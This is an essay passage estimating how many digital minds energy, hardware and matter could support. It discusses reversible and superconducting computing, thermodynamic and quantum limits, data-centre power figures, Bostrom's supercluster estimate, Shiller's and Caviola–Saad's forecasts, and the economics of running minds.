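The theory is over 50 years old, but the hardware is still at an early stage. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing reported tests of a chip called Ice River, made with an ordinary 22-nanometre process. A resonator on the chip moves charge back and forth between the power supply and the circuits. According to the company, energy recovery cut consumption by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 1.8 (about 30–45%), depending on what the resonator was driving.

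That is an achievement because it includes losses in the power supply, which earlier proposals often left out. But ordinary AI chips have been improving by about 40% a year, so they achieve a gain of this size in one or two years. The Ice River circuits were also small test structures, and a processor for AI would need to recover energy across billions of transistors and in its memory.

Superconducting circuits have come much closer to the limit. Around 2020, researchers at Yokohama National University built a small adiabatic processor called MANA, which works at 4.2 kelvin. They reported that each switch used about 1.4 × 10^-21 joules, half the Landauer limit at room temperature but about 35 times the limit at 4.2 kelvin. A refrigerator typically uses around 1,000 joules to remove one joule of heat at that temperature, which raises the total to about 1.4 × 10^-18 joules per switch. Mamaluy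 and colleagues calculate that one of the best ordinary transistors uses 20 to 35 times as much. But MANA handled only four bits at a time, and nobody has made a superconducting chip with nearly as many switches as an AI chip.

### Errors, heat and the quantum speed limit

Thermal noise and faulty parts will sometimes flip a bit in any computer. To correct the error, the machine must locate the flipped bit and eventually erase the information about its location. Suppose a reversible computer does 10^15 operations per second and makes one error in every 10^12. Identifying each of the 1,000 errors per second takes about 40 bits, so the machine must erase 40,000 bits per second, which takes at least about 10^-16 watts. The extra circuits for finding errors would use far more power. They are essential, because a computer that runs backwards from a wrong result will not return to its starting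 state.

Heat removal is a more serious limit. A machine produces heat throughout its volume, but the heat has to leave through its surface. Doubling a cube's width gives it eight times the volume and four times the surface, so twice as much heat must pass through each square centimetre.

This would constrain fast minds most, because their machines have to be compact as well as powerful. At a million times human speed, the central case needs a gigawatt on today's hardware, in a machine at most 38 centimetres wide. A cube of that width would have to shed more than a billion watts per square metre, about 18 times what the Sun's surface emits. Removing the heat with water that warmed by 50 degrees would take about five cubic metres per second. Even if a single pipe filled the whole width of the box, leaving no room for the computer, the water would have to move at over 30 metres per second.

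Chips 100 times as efficient would need about 50 litres of cooling water per second, which is difficult but conceivable. A mind running at human speed doesn't have this problem, because its 1,000 watts of heat can be spread over as much space as needed.

Quantum mechanics sets a limit on speed. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a physical system can pass through only so many distinguishable states per second:

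maximum operations per second = 4E ÷ h

E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level, and h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. The machine has to contain this energy but doesn't have to use it up. For 10^15 operations per second, E is 1.7 × 10^-19 joules, about half the energy of one photon of green light.

In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd applied the formula to an "ultimate laptop", a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass became energy available for computing, it would have 9 × 10^16 joules and could do 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. It would be a ball of radiation at about 600 million degrees. If the radiation escaped freely, the laptop would shine about as brightly as the Sun and lose all its mass in less than a billionth of a second. Even at that rate, the light would carry away only about one bit for every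 ten billion operations, so the laptop would have to be almost perfectly reversible and free of errors.

Physics does not rule out Lloyd's figure, but no known engineering method leads towards it. The Margolus–Levitin limit will not restrict any machine people can now imagine building, and the Landauer limit is also remote. For minds running at human speed, the first constraints will be energy losses in circuits and memory and the price of the hardware. For much faster minds, removing heat and moving signals will be difficult.

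### Working in the cold

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so erasing a bit at 30 kelvin takes a tenth of the energy it takes at 300. A refrigerator can't exploit this. Moving heat from a cold place at temperature Tc to a warm one at temperature Th multiplies it by at least Th ÷ Tc. The total is then:

kTc ln 2 × (Th ÷ Tc) = kTh ln 2

Refrigerating a computer doesn't lower the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, once the refrigerator's own energy use is counted. Even an ideal refrigerator uses as much energy as is saved by erasing the bit at the lower temperature. Only naturally colder surroundings can lower the limit. Refrigeration may still help real circuits, because it reduces leakage and allows the use of superconductors.

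Space is filled with radiation left over from the Big Bang, which has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. If a computer could release its heat at that temperature, the minimum energy it needed to erase a bit would be about 110 times lower than in a warm room.

However, a cold computer would have to be huge or slow, because cold surfaces radiate little heat. A perfect radiator needs about 2 square metres to get rid of 1,000 watts at 300 kelvin, and about 22,000 at 30 kelvin. Each square metre therefore radiates a ten-thousandth as much heat at 30 kelvin as at 300. Each erasure takes a tenth of the energy at the lower temperature, so a square metre of radiator can support a thousandth as many erasures per second.

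### Waiting for a colder universe

As the universe expands, its background radiation cools. *That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie*, a 2017 paper by Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković, argued that an advanced civilisation might therefore store its resources and sleep until the universe was much colder. The temperature should eventually level off at around 3 × 10^-30 kelvin, because the accelerating expansion produces a trace of radiation. Reaching that temperature would take more than a trillion years, but each joule could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can now.

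Sandberg and his co-authors offered this as a possible answer to Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of aliens in such a large and old universe. If aliens wanted to do as much computing as possible, most of them might be waiting. They called this waiting aestivation, the term for animals sleeping through a hot season.

Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that a civilisation doesn't need to wait. They pointed out that the proposal assumes a computer can get rid of entropy only by releasing heat into the background radiation. That may be true in the distant future, but the universe today is full of matter that is far from its maximum entropy. A computer can transfer one bit of entropy to that matter for every bit it erases, whatever the temperature of the background.

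For example, a billion bits of blank memory can absorb a billion bits of a computer's unwanted information, whether the universe is at 3 kelvin or 3 × 10^-30 kelvin.

A joule of heat released into a colder background allows more erasures, as the Landauer formula implies, and the reply doesn't dispute this. It shows that a civilisation could use that advantage later without staying idle in the meantime. The civilisation could compute now, fill its blank memory with unwanted results, and erase them once the universe was cold.

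## How many minds a given amount of power and matter could support

Four quantities determine how many digital minds a power supply can run at human speed:

N = f × P × η ÷ C

The number of minds that a power supply can run is fPη/C, where P is the total power in watts, f is the share of it that goes to running minds, η is the number of operations the machines perform per joule, and C is the number of operations per second that each mind needs. For example, a gigawatt (10^9 watts) used entirely for minds would run a million of them at 10^12 operations per joule and the central brain-equivalent estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s.

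A mind that runs s times faster than a human needs s times as many operations per second, so the number becomes:

N = f × P × η ÷ (C × s)

The same gigawatt could run a million minds at human speed or a thousand minds at 1,000 times human speed. Each group would live through a million subjective years in total per calendar year, if a subjective year counts the same at either speed.

### A data centre, a planet and a star

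Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2, SpaceX's AI data centre in Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts. In November 2026 only the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle had more power, with about 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity. Both rankings could be right, because a site with more efficient chips can do more computing with less power.

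At 10^12 operations per joule, Colossus 2 could run 946,000 brain-equivalents. Host computers and idle chips also use power, which would cut the total to about 600,000 at Google's measured ratios. For comparison, the city of San Diego has about 1.4 million residents and draws an average of 800 megawatts of electricity.

For larger power supplies, Sharma uses the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they command. Sharma assumes 10^16 FLOP/s per brain, so the table multiplies his totals by ten. Its figures are based on all the power going to minds at today's 10^12 operations per joule. The last column covers brain-equivalents from 10^17 down to 10^13 FLOP/s.

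| Power supply | Watts | Minds, central case | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 9.5 × 10^8 | 950,000 | 9,500 to 95 million |
| Humanity's present energy use | 2 × 10^13 | 20 billion | 200 million to 2 trillion |
| Kardashev's planetary civilisation | 10^16 | 10 trillion | 100 billion to 10^15 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^23 | 3.8 × 10^21 to 3.8 × 10^25 |

The second row is the best test of the claim that digital minds would use energy better, because 8.1 billion people live on that amount of energy now. It could run 20 billion digital minds, only two and a half times as many. Including cooling, idling and manufacture raises the power needed per mind to 1,900 watts and lowers the total to about 10 billion minds. If power stations had to burn fuel to supply the electricity, the total would fall further, to about 4 billion. So the central case gives no clear advantage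 at today's efficiency. If chips reached half the estimated efficiency ceiling for conventional 16-bit arithmetic, each mind would draw about 7 watts, and the same energy could run nearly 3 trillion.

Data centres used about 0.24% of humanity's energy in 2024, and Sharma assumes that AI accounted for 5–30% of their computing. By his method, that comes to 2 to 11 million brain-equivalents. Providing one for each of 10 billion people would take half of humanity's energy at today's efficiency, 5% if chips became ten times as efficient, and 0.5% if they became a hundred times as efficient.

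### Which input matters most

The table shows how far each input could move the total for Earth.

| Input | Range | Highest total ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second per mind | 10^13 to 10^17 | 10,000 |
| Share of energy for computing | 0.1% to 50% | 500 |
| Operations per joule | 10^12 to 2.9 × 10^14 | 290 |
| AI's share of computing in 2024 | 5% to 30% | 6 |
| Data-centre overhead | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.4 |

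The share of energy comes from Sharma's long-run range, and the upper efficiency figure is the ceiling Ho and colleagues estimated for 16-bit arithmetic. Societies choose the share of energy and engineers can improve the efficiency, but nobody yet knows how much computation a mind needs.

Sharma concludes that physical capacity doesn't limit machine thinking, and that the important questions are about who gets access to it. That holds at the central estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain. But if each mind needed 10^17 FLOP/s, all of humanity's energy would run only 200 million minds, a fortieth of the human population. Physical capacity would then severely limit machine thinking until chips improved or the energy supply grew.

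### How much matter a mind takes up

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 AI accelerators, draws 120 kilowatts and weighs roughly 1.5 tonnes. At 10^12 operations per joule, it provides 120 brain-equivalents in the central case. Each requires 12.5 kilograms of hardware, which is about nine times the weight of a human brain (about 1.4 kilograms) and a sixth of the weight of a human body (about 70 kilograms). Across the range of values for a brain-equivalent, the hardware for one weighs between 125 grams and 1.25 tonnes.

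A rack also needs transformers, batteries, backup generators and chillers. If these weigh 20 kilograms per kilowatt, which is a rough guess, each mind's share rises to about 32 kilograms, or half the mass of a human body. Solar power adds much more, because supplying one kilowatt around the clock takes about five kilowatts of panels, which weigh some 250 kilograms, not counting batteries for the night. The mind then needs four times the mass of a human body, though a fair comparison would also count the tractors, barns and lorries used to feed a person.

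These figures assume that computation determines the size of the machine, but memory would matter more for a brain emulation. Holding one brain's synapses in memory would take the 200 to 2,000 accelerators estimated earlier, which would fill 3 to 28 racks weighing 4 to 43 tonnes. If Colossus 2 consisted entirely of such racks, it could hold 280 to 2,800 emulations rather than a million.

Those racks would have enough arithmetic capacity to run each emulation at 340 to 3,400 times human speed. If the emulations could run that fast, the data centre would still produce nearly a million subjective years per calendar year, and the matter per lived year would again be small. At human speed, nearly all the arithmetic capacity would sit unused. Emulations on present hardware would therefore use matter efficiently only if a small number of them ran very fast, and delays between processors might prevent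 them from reaching those speeds.

Matter also becomes scarce at the scale of a star. The Sun could power 3.8 × 10^23 minds today, but at 12.5 kilograms each, their racks would weigh 4.8 × 10^24 kilograms, about 80% of the mass of the Earth. The Earth is mostly iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium, so the rarer metals in electronics would run out much sooner.

### Bostrom's supercluster

The best-known estimate for the far future comes from Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which asks how many lives humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. He assumes that:

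1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10^13 stars.
2. Each star could power a planet-sized computer that performs 10^42 operations per second.
3. A human mind needs at most about 10^17 operations per second, and simulating its surroundings takes little more.
4. Minds on such computers would have experiences like those of people.

Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives 10^38 minds at a time. If each life lasts a century, each century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives, or roughly 10^29 per second. With a brain-equivalent of 10^15, the totals would be a hundred times higher.

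This estimate requires computers powered by a star like the Sun to perform 2.6 × 10^15 operations per joule, which is nine times the 16-bit ceiling for conventional chips but only about half the central ceiling for 4-bit arithmetic. The saving in matter would be harder to achieve than this energy efficiency. An Earth-sized mass would allow 0.6 kilograms for each mind of 10^17 operations per second, about 1/2,000 of the 1.25 tonnes of rack that such a mind would need now. The estimate also assumes that ten trillion stars would be settled and that the minds would be conscious, which are larger assumptions still.

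Bostrom also gives a deliberately cautious estimate for biological people, supposing that 10^10 of them could live around an average star, or 10^23 in the supercluster. Digital minds would then outnumber them by a factor of 10^15, mostly because the estimates allow each person far more energy than each digital mind. Ten billion people around the Sun would have nearly 4 × 10^16 watts each, whereas each digital mind would have 38. If people used 10,000 watts each, as in a rich country, the Sun's energy could support 3.8 × 10^22 of them, and digital minds would outnumber them by a factor of only about 260. Building homes for so many people would take an enormous amount of matter, so the real ratio might be higher, but it would then reflect a shortage of living space as well as the efficiency of computers.

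### How many minds people will want by 2050

Physical limits don't predict how many digital minds people will build. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026), a report for Rethink Priorities, makes two estimates, one from demand and one from the supply of computing. Shiller counts AI systems that show enough of five outward traits: stable goals, a consistent personality, an ability to act in an environment, learning, and general intelligence. He leaves open whether they would be conscious.

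To estimate demand, he considered possible products, including virtual friends, AI researchers, household robots, military drones and characters in simulated worlds. For each, he estimated when a viable product would appear, how many people might want one, and how quickly they would adopt it, then added the results.

| Year | Median | Mean | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
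| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 43 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion |

Shiller concludes that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. His mean estimate reaches hundreds of millions in 2030, and his median estimate does so in about 2035. Companions and other social products make up most of the median total. Digital minds that act as researchers, office workers or simulated characters dominate the mean, because they are unlikely to become common but could be extremely numerous if they do.

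The median column probably understates a typical outcome, because it adds up the medians of separate products. Suppose ten independent products each have a 40% chance of reaching 100 million users and a 60% chance of getting no users. Each product's median is zero, so the medians sum to zero, yet there is a 99% chance that at least one product succeeds. The high column has the opposite problem, because it adds up the upper limits as though every product would reach its limit together.

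### Whether there will be enough computing

Shiller estimates from sales of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips that the world makes the equivalent of about 5 million of them a year. Together these can perform about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s at their peak, or 13 million brain-equivalents. At that rate, it would take over 600 years to make enough chips for one brain-equivalent per living person, but he expects a chip to last only five to eight years. Chip production is therefore a tighter limit at present than energy.

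He then describes five scenarios for how far chips and factories might improve. The table shows the total computing power in each scenario in 2050, and the number of minds that 0.1% of it could run. The last column counts copies of a small language model, Llama-2 7B, instead of brain-equivalents. Each copy writes 100 tokens a second, which takes about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

| Scenario | Computing per dollar | Chip production | FLOP/s in 2050 | Minds at 10^15 FLOP/s | Minds at small-model size |
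|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly conservative | no change | no change | 1.0 × 10^23 | 100,000 | 74 million |
| Rather conservative | 4 times | 3 times | 2.0 × 10^24 | 2 million | 1.4 billion |
| Moderate | 16 times | 10 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 33 million | 23 billion |
| Rather optimistic | 64 times | 25 times | 4.0 × 10^26 | 400 million | 280 billion |
| Highly optimistic | 512 times | 50 times | 3.1 × 10^27 | 3.1 billion | 2.2 trillion |

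Shiller considers shares from 0.001% to 10% and thinks 0.001–0.1% is most likely. Production would cost about $1 trillion a year in the moderate scenario and about $5 trillion a year in the highly optimistic one.

The two measures of a mind differ by a factor of 700. He prefers to look at current AI models because future systems probably won't copy brains. He thinks small models fall short more because of their training and design than their size. If so, they might become minds without using much more computation. But nobody has built a system of that size with all five traits, let alone one as capable as a person, so the billions in the last column are much more speculative than the computing totals.

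He concludes from these figures that computing is unlikely to be a hard limit, and that interest, comfort and felt need will matter more. A more demanding calculation than his supports this. If each of the 1.3 billion minds in his median forecast for 2050 needed 10^15 FLOP/s and ran continuously, together they would need about 4% of the computing in the moderate scenario. If they ran for only six hours a week, as he expects of a virtual friend, they would need about 0.15%. These are shares of peak capacity, so the shares of real capacity would be several times higher. In the highly conservative scenario, there would not be enough computing to run them all continuously.

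Electricity is a bigger obstacle than the conclusion suggests. Shiller thinks power need not be a major limit up to 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP/s, even without much better chips. The moderate scenario needs at least 30 times that much computation, so it relies on large gains in energy efficiency. The highly optimistic scenario would use half as much energy as humanity does now, even if every chip reached the 16-bit ceiling.

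### How soon digital minds might matter as much as people

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 researchers and forecasters how quickly digital minds would spread. They define digital minds more strictly than Shiller does, requiring subjective experience and at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, 40% that someone will create one by 2040, and 65% by 2100.

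The respondents then assumed that a machine-learning system becomes the first digital mind by 2040. They estimated how many years it would take for all digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare as a given number of humans. The last column adds the power that the same number of brain-equivalents would draw at today's efficiency.

| Humans matched | Median wait | Mean wait, without "never" | Power today |
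|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 13 years | 1 megawatt |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33 years | 1 gigawatt |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89 years | 1 terawatt |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 498 years | 1,000 terawatts |

The means are much longer because a few respondents expected very slow growth. Those who expected fast growth pointed out that the chips used to train the first digital mind could run many copies of it.

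That argument works well for a thousand or a million minds, which existing data centres could power. At today's efficiency, a billion would take a third of the world's electricity, and a trillion would take 50 times humanity's total energy use. Even at the 16-bit ceiling, a trillion would need about as much electricity as the world now generates. One respondent suggested that enough effective computing might exist anyway, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. Ten years at that rate would cut the computation needed almost 60,000-fold, but nobody knows whether the computation needed for experience would shrink too.

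Another respondent noted that total capacity for welfare need not be proportional to the number of minds, since one digital mind might be capable of far more happiness or suffering than a person. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. Assuming an early start also favours fast growth, because it implies that digital minds are fairly easy to make.

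### What counts as one mind

Suppose a server runs one language model that uses 22 billion parameters for each token. It serves 64 users at once, writing 61 tokens a second for each, and every user talks to a companion with its own name and memories. If each companion is active for six hours a week and demand is spread evenly, the server can support 1,792 companions, 28 times the number active at any moment.

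| What one counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Computation done, in brain-equivalents | 0.17 |
| Copies of the model | 1 |
| Conversations in progress | 64 |
| Companions | 1,792 |
| Subjects of experience | unknown, possibly none |

Estimates of how many minds the same machine supports while doing the same work range from less than one to nearly 2,000. Shiller counts each AI companion because he defines individuals by their relationships with users. This suits a study of how AI will affect society, but if experience depends on computation, 28 companions that take turns on the same hardware have no more experience in total than one that runs all week.

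Experience might not divide in any of these ways. One of Caviola and Saad's respondents thought it plausible that language models have small amounts of experience scattered over a vast number of separate moments. Another imagined that all the data centres running Anthropic's Claude might together have a single, possibly important experience. Depending on the view, the same energy use could support a huge number of tiny subjects or one enormous subject.

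Shiller also weights the count, multiplying the number of minds by their active hours and by a score for how strongly they show the five traits. A virtual friend scores 0.87 and is active for about 312 hours a year. A virtual researcher scores 0.36, but Shiller expects it to work for ten subjective years per calendar year. By this measure, one researcher counts for as much as 116 friends. The weights are rough, but they show why a forecast of billions of companions is a poor guide to the total amount of digital experience.

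Minds can also be counted by the words they produce. Litowitz and colleagues calculate that the upper projection for US AI electricity use in 2028, 326 terawatt-hours, could generate 169,000 words a day for every person on Earth. A person speaks about 16,000 words a day, so this output would equal the daily speech of about 85 billion people. The same electricity would run only 37 million brain-equivalents.

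### Why cheaper thinking may use more energy

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that James Watt's efficient steam engine had increased Britain's use of coal, because it made steam power worthwhile in industries that had never used it. Litowitz and colleagues expect the same of AI. If the energy per token falls to a tenth and people use 30 times as many tokens, total energy use triples.

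They say demand increased sharply after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model in January 2025, but they don't measure how much of the growth came from lower prices. They estimate that the world used about 10^12 tokens a day in mid-2024, while another analysis puts the figure for 2025 at 10^13 to 10^14. Some of that increase may come from counting input tokens as well as output tokens.

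In data centres, too, efficiency gains have not reduced total energy use so far, although much of the growth in energy use would probably have happened without them. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold each year. Chips become only about 1.4 times as efficient each year, so the largest site's power must have more than doubled annually.

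Whether the rebound continues depends on what people use AI for. Shiller points out that demand for companionship is limited by the number of people and their free hours. Research and simulations have no such limit. He also imagines people using 10,000 times as much computing as now to get slightly better pictures or advice. Extra energy would then go to improving products without increasing the number of minds.

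### Competition and subsistence

If digital minds could do paid work, competition might determine both how many there are and how well they live. At 2023 prices for H100 chips and electricity, and with chips lasting five years, the central digital mind would cost about $1 an hour for hardware and 10 cents for power. If it could do a person's job, its owner would profit from running another copy whenever the work paid more than $1.10 an hour, and each new copy would push wages down. While chips were scarce, their price would rise instead, and chip makers would collect most of the gain.

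Hanson's emulations end up with wages near the cost of running them. Such an economy would support close to the largest possible number of minds, because it would spend almost nothing on making any of them better off. It would also reward owners for removing any computation that doesn't earn money. That might include much of what makes a life worth living, so the largest population need not have the most well-being. According to Shiller, the AI systems with the greatest economic potential may also be the ones we have the least reason to count as minds.

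Biological people could not live on $1.10 an hour in a rich country. According to *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, Shulman and Bostrom worry that an equal basic income for everyone might have to fall below what a human needs to survive. The essay argues that fairness doesn't require equal payments, since many countries already give disabled people more because their needs are greater.

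Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that humans might do 90% as well with 0.01% of all resources as with 100%, because digital workers would make the economy so productive. The essay criticizes them for not explaining how they reached this. Today, 0.01% of humanity's energy use is a quarter of a watt per person. For that share to give everyone the present average of 2,500 watts, the economy would need about 2 × 10^17 watts, slightly more than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.
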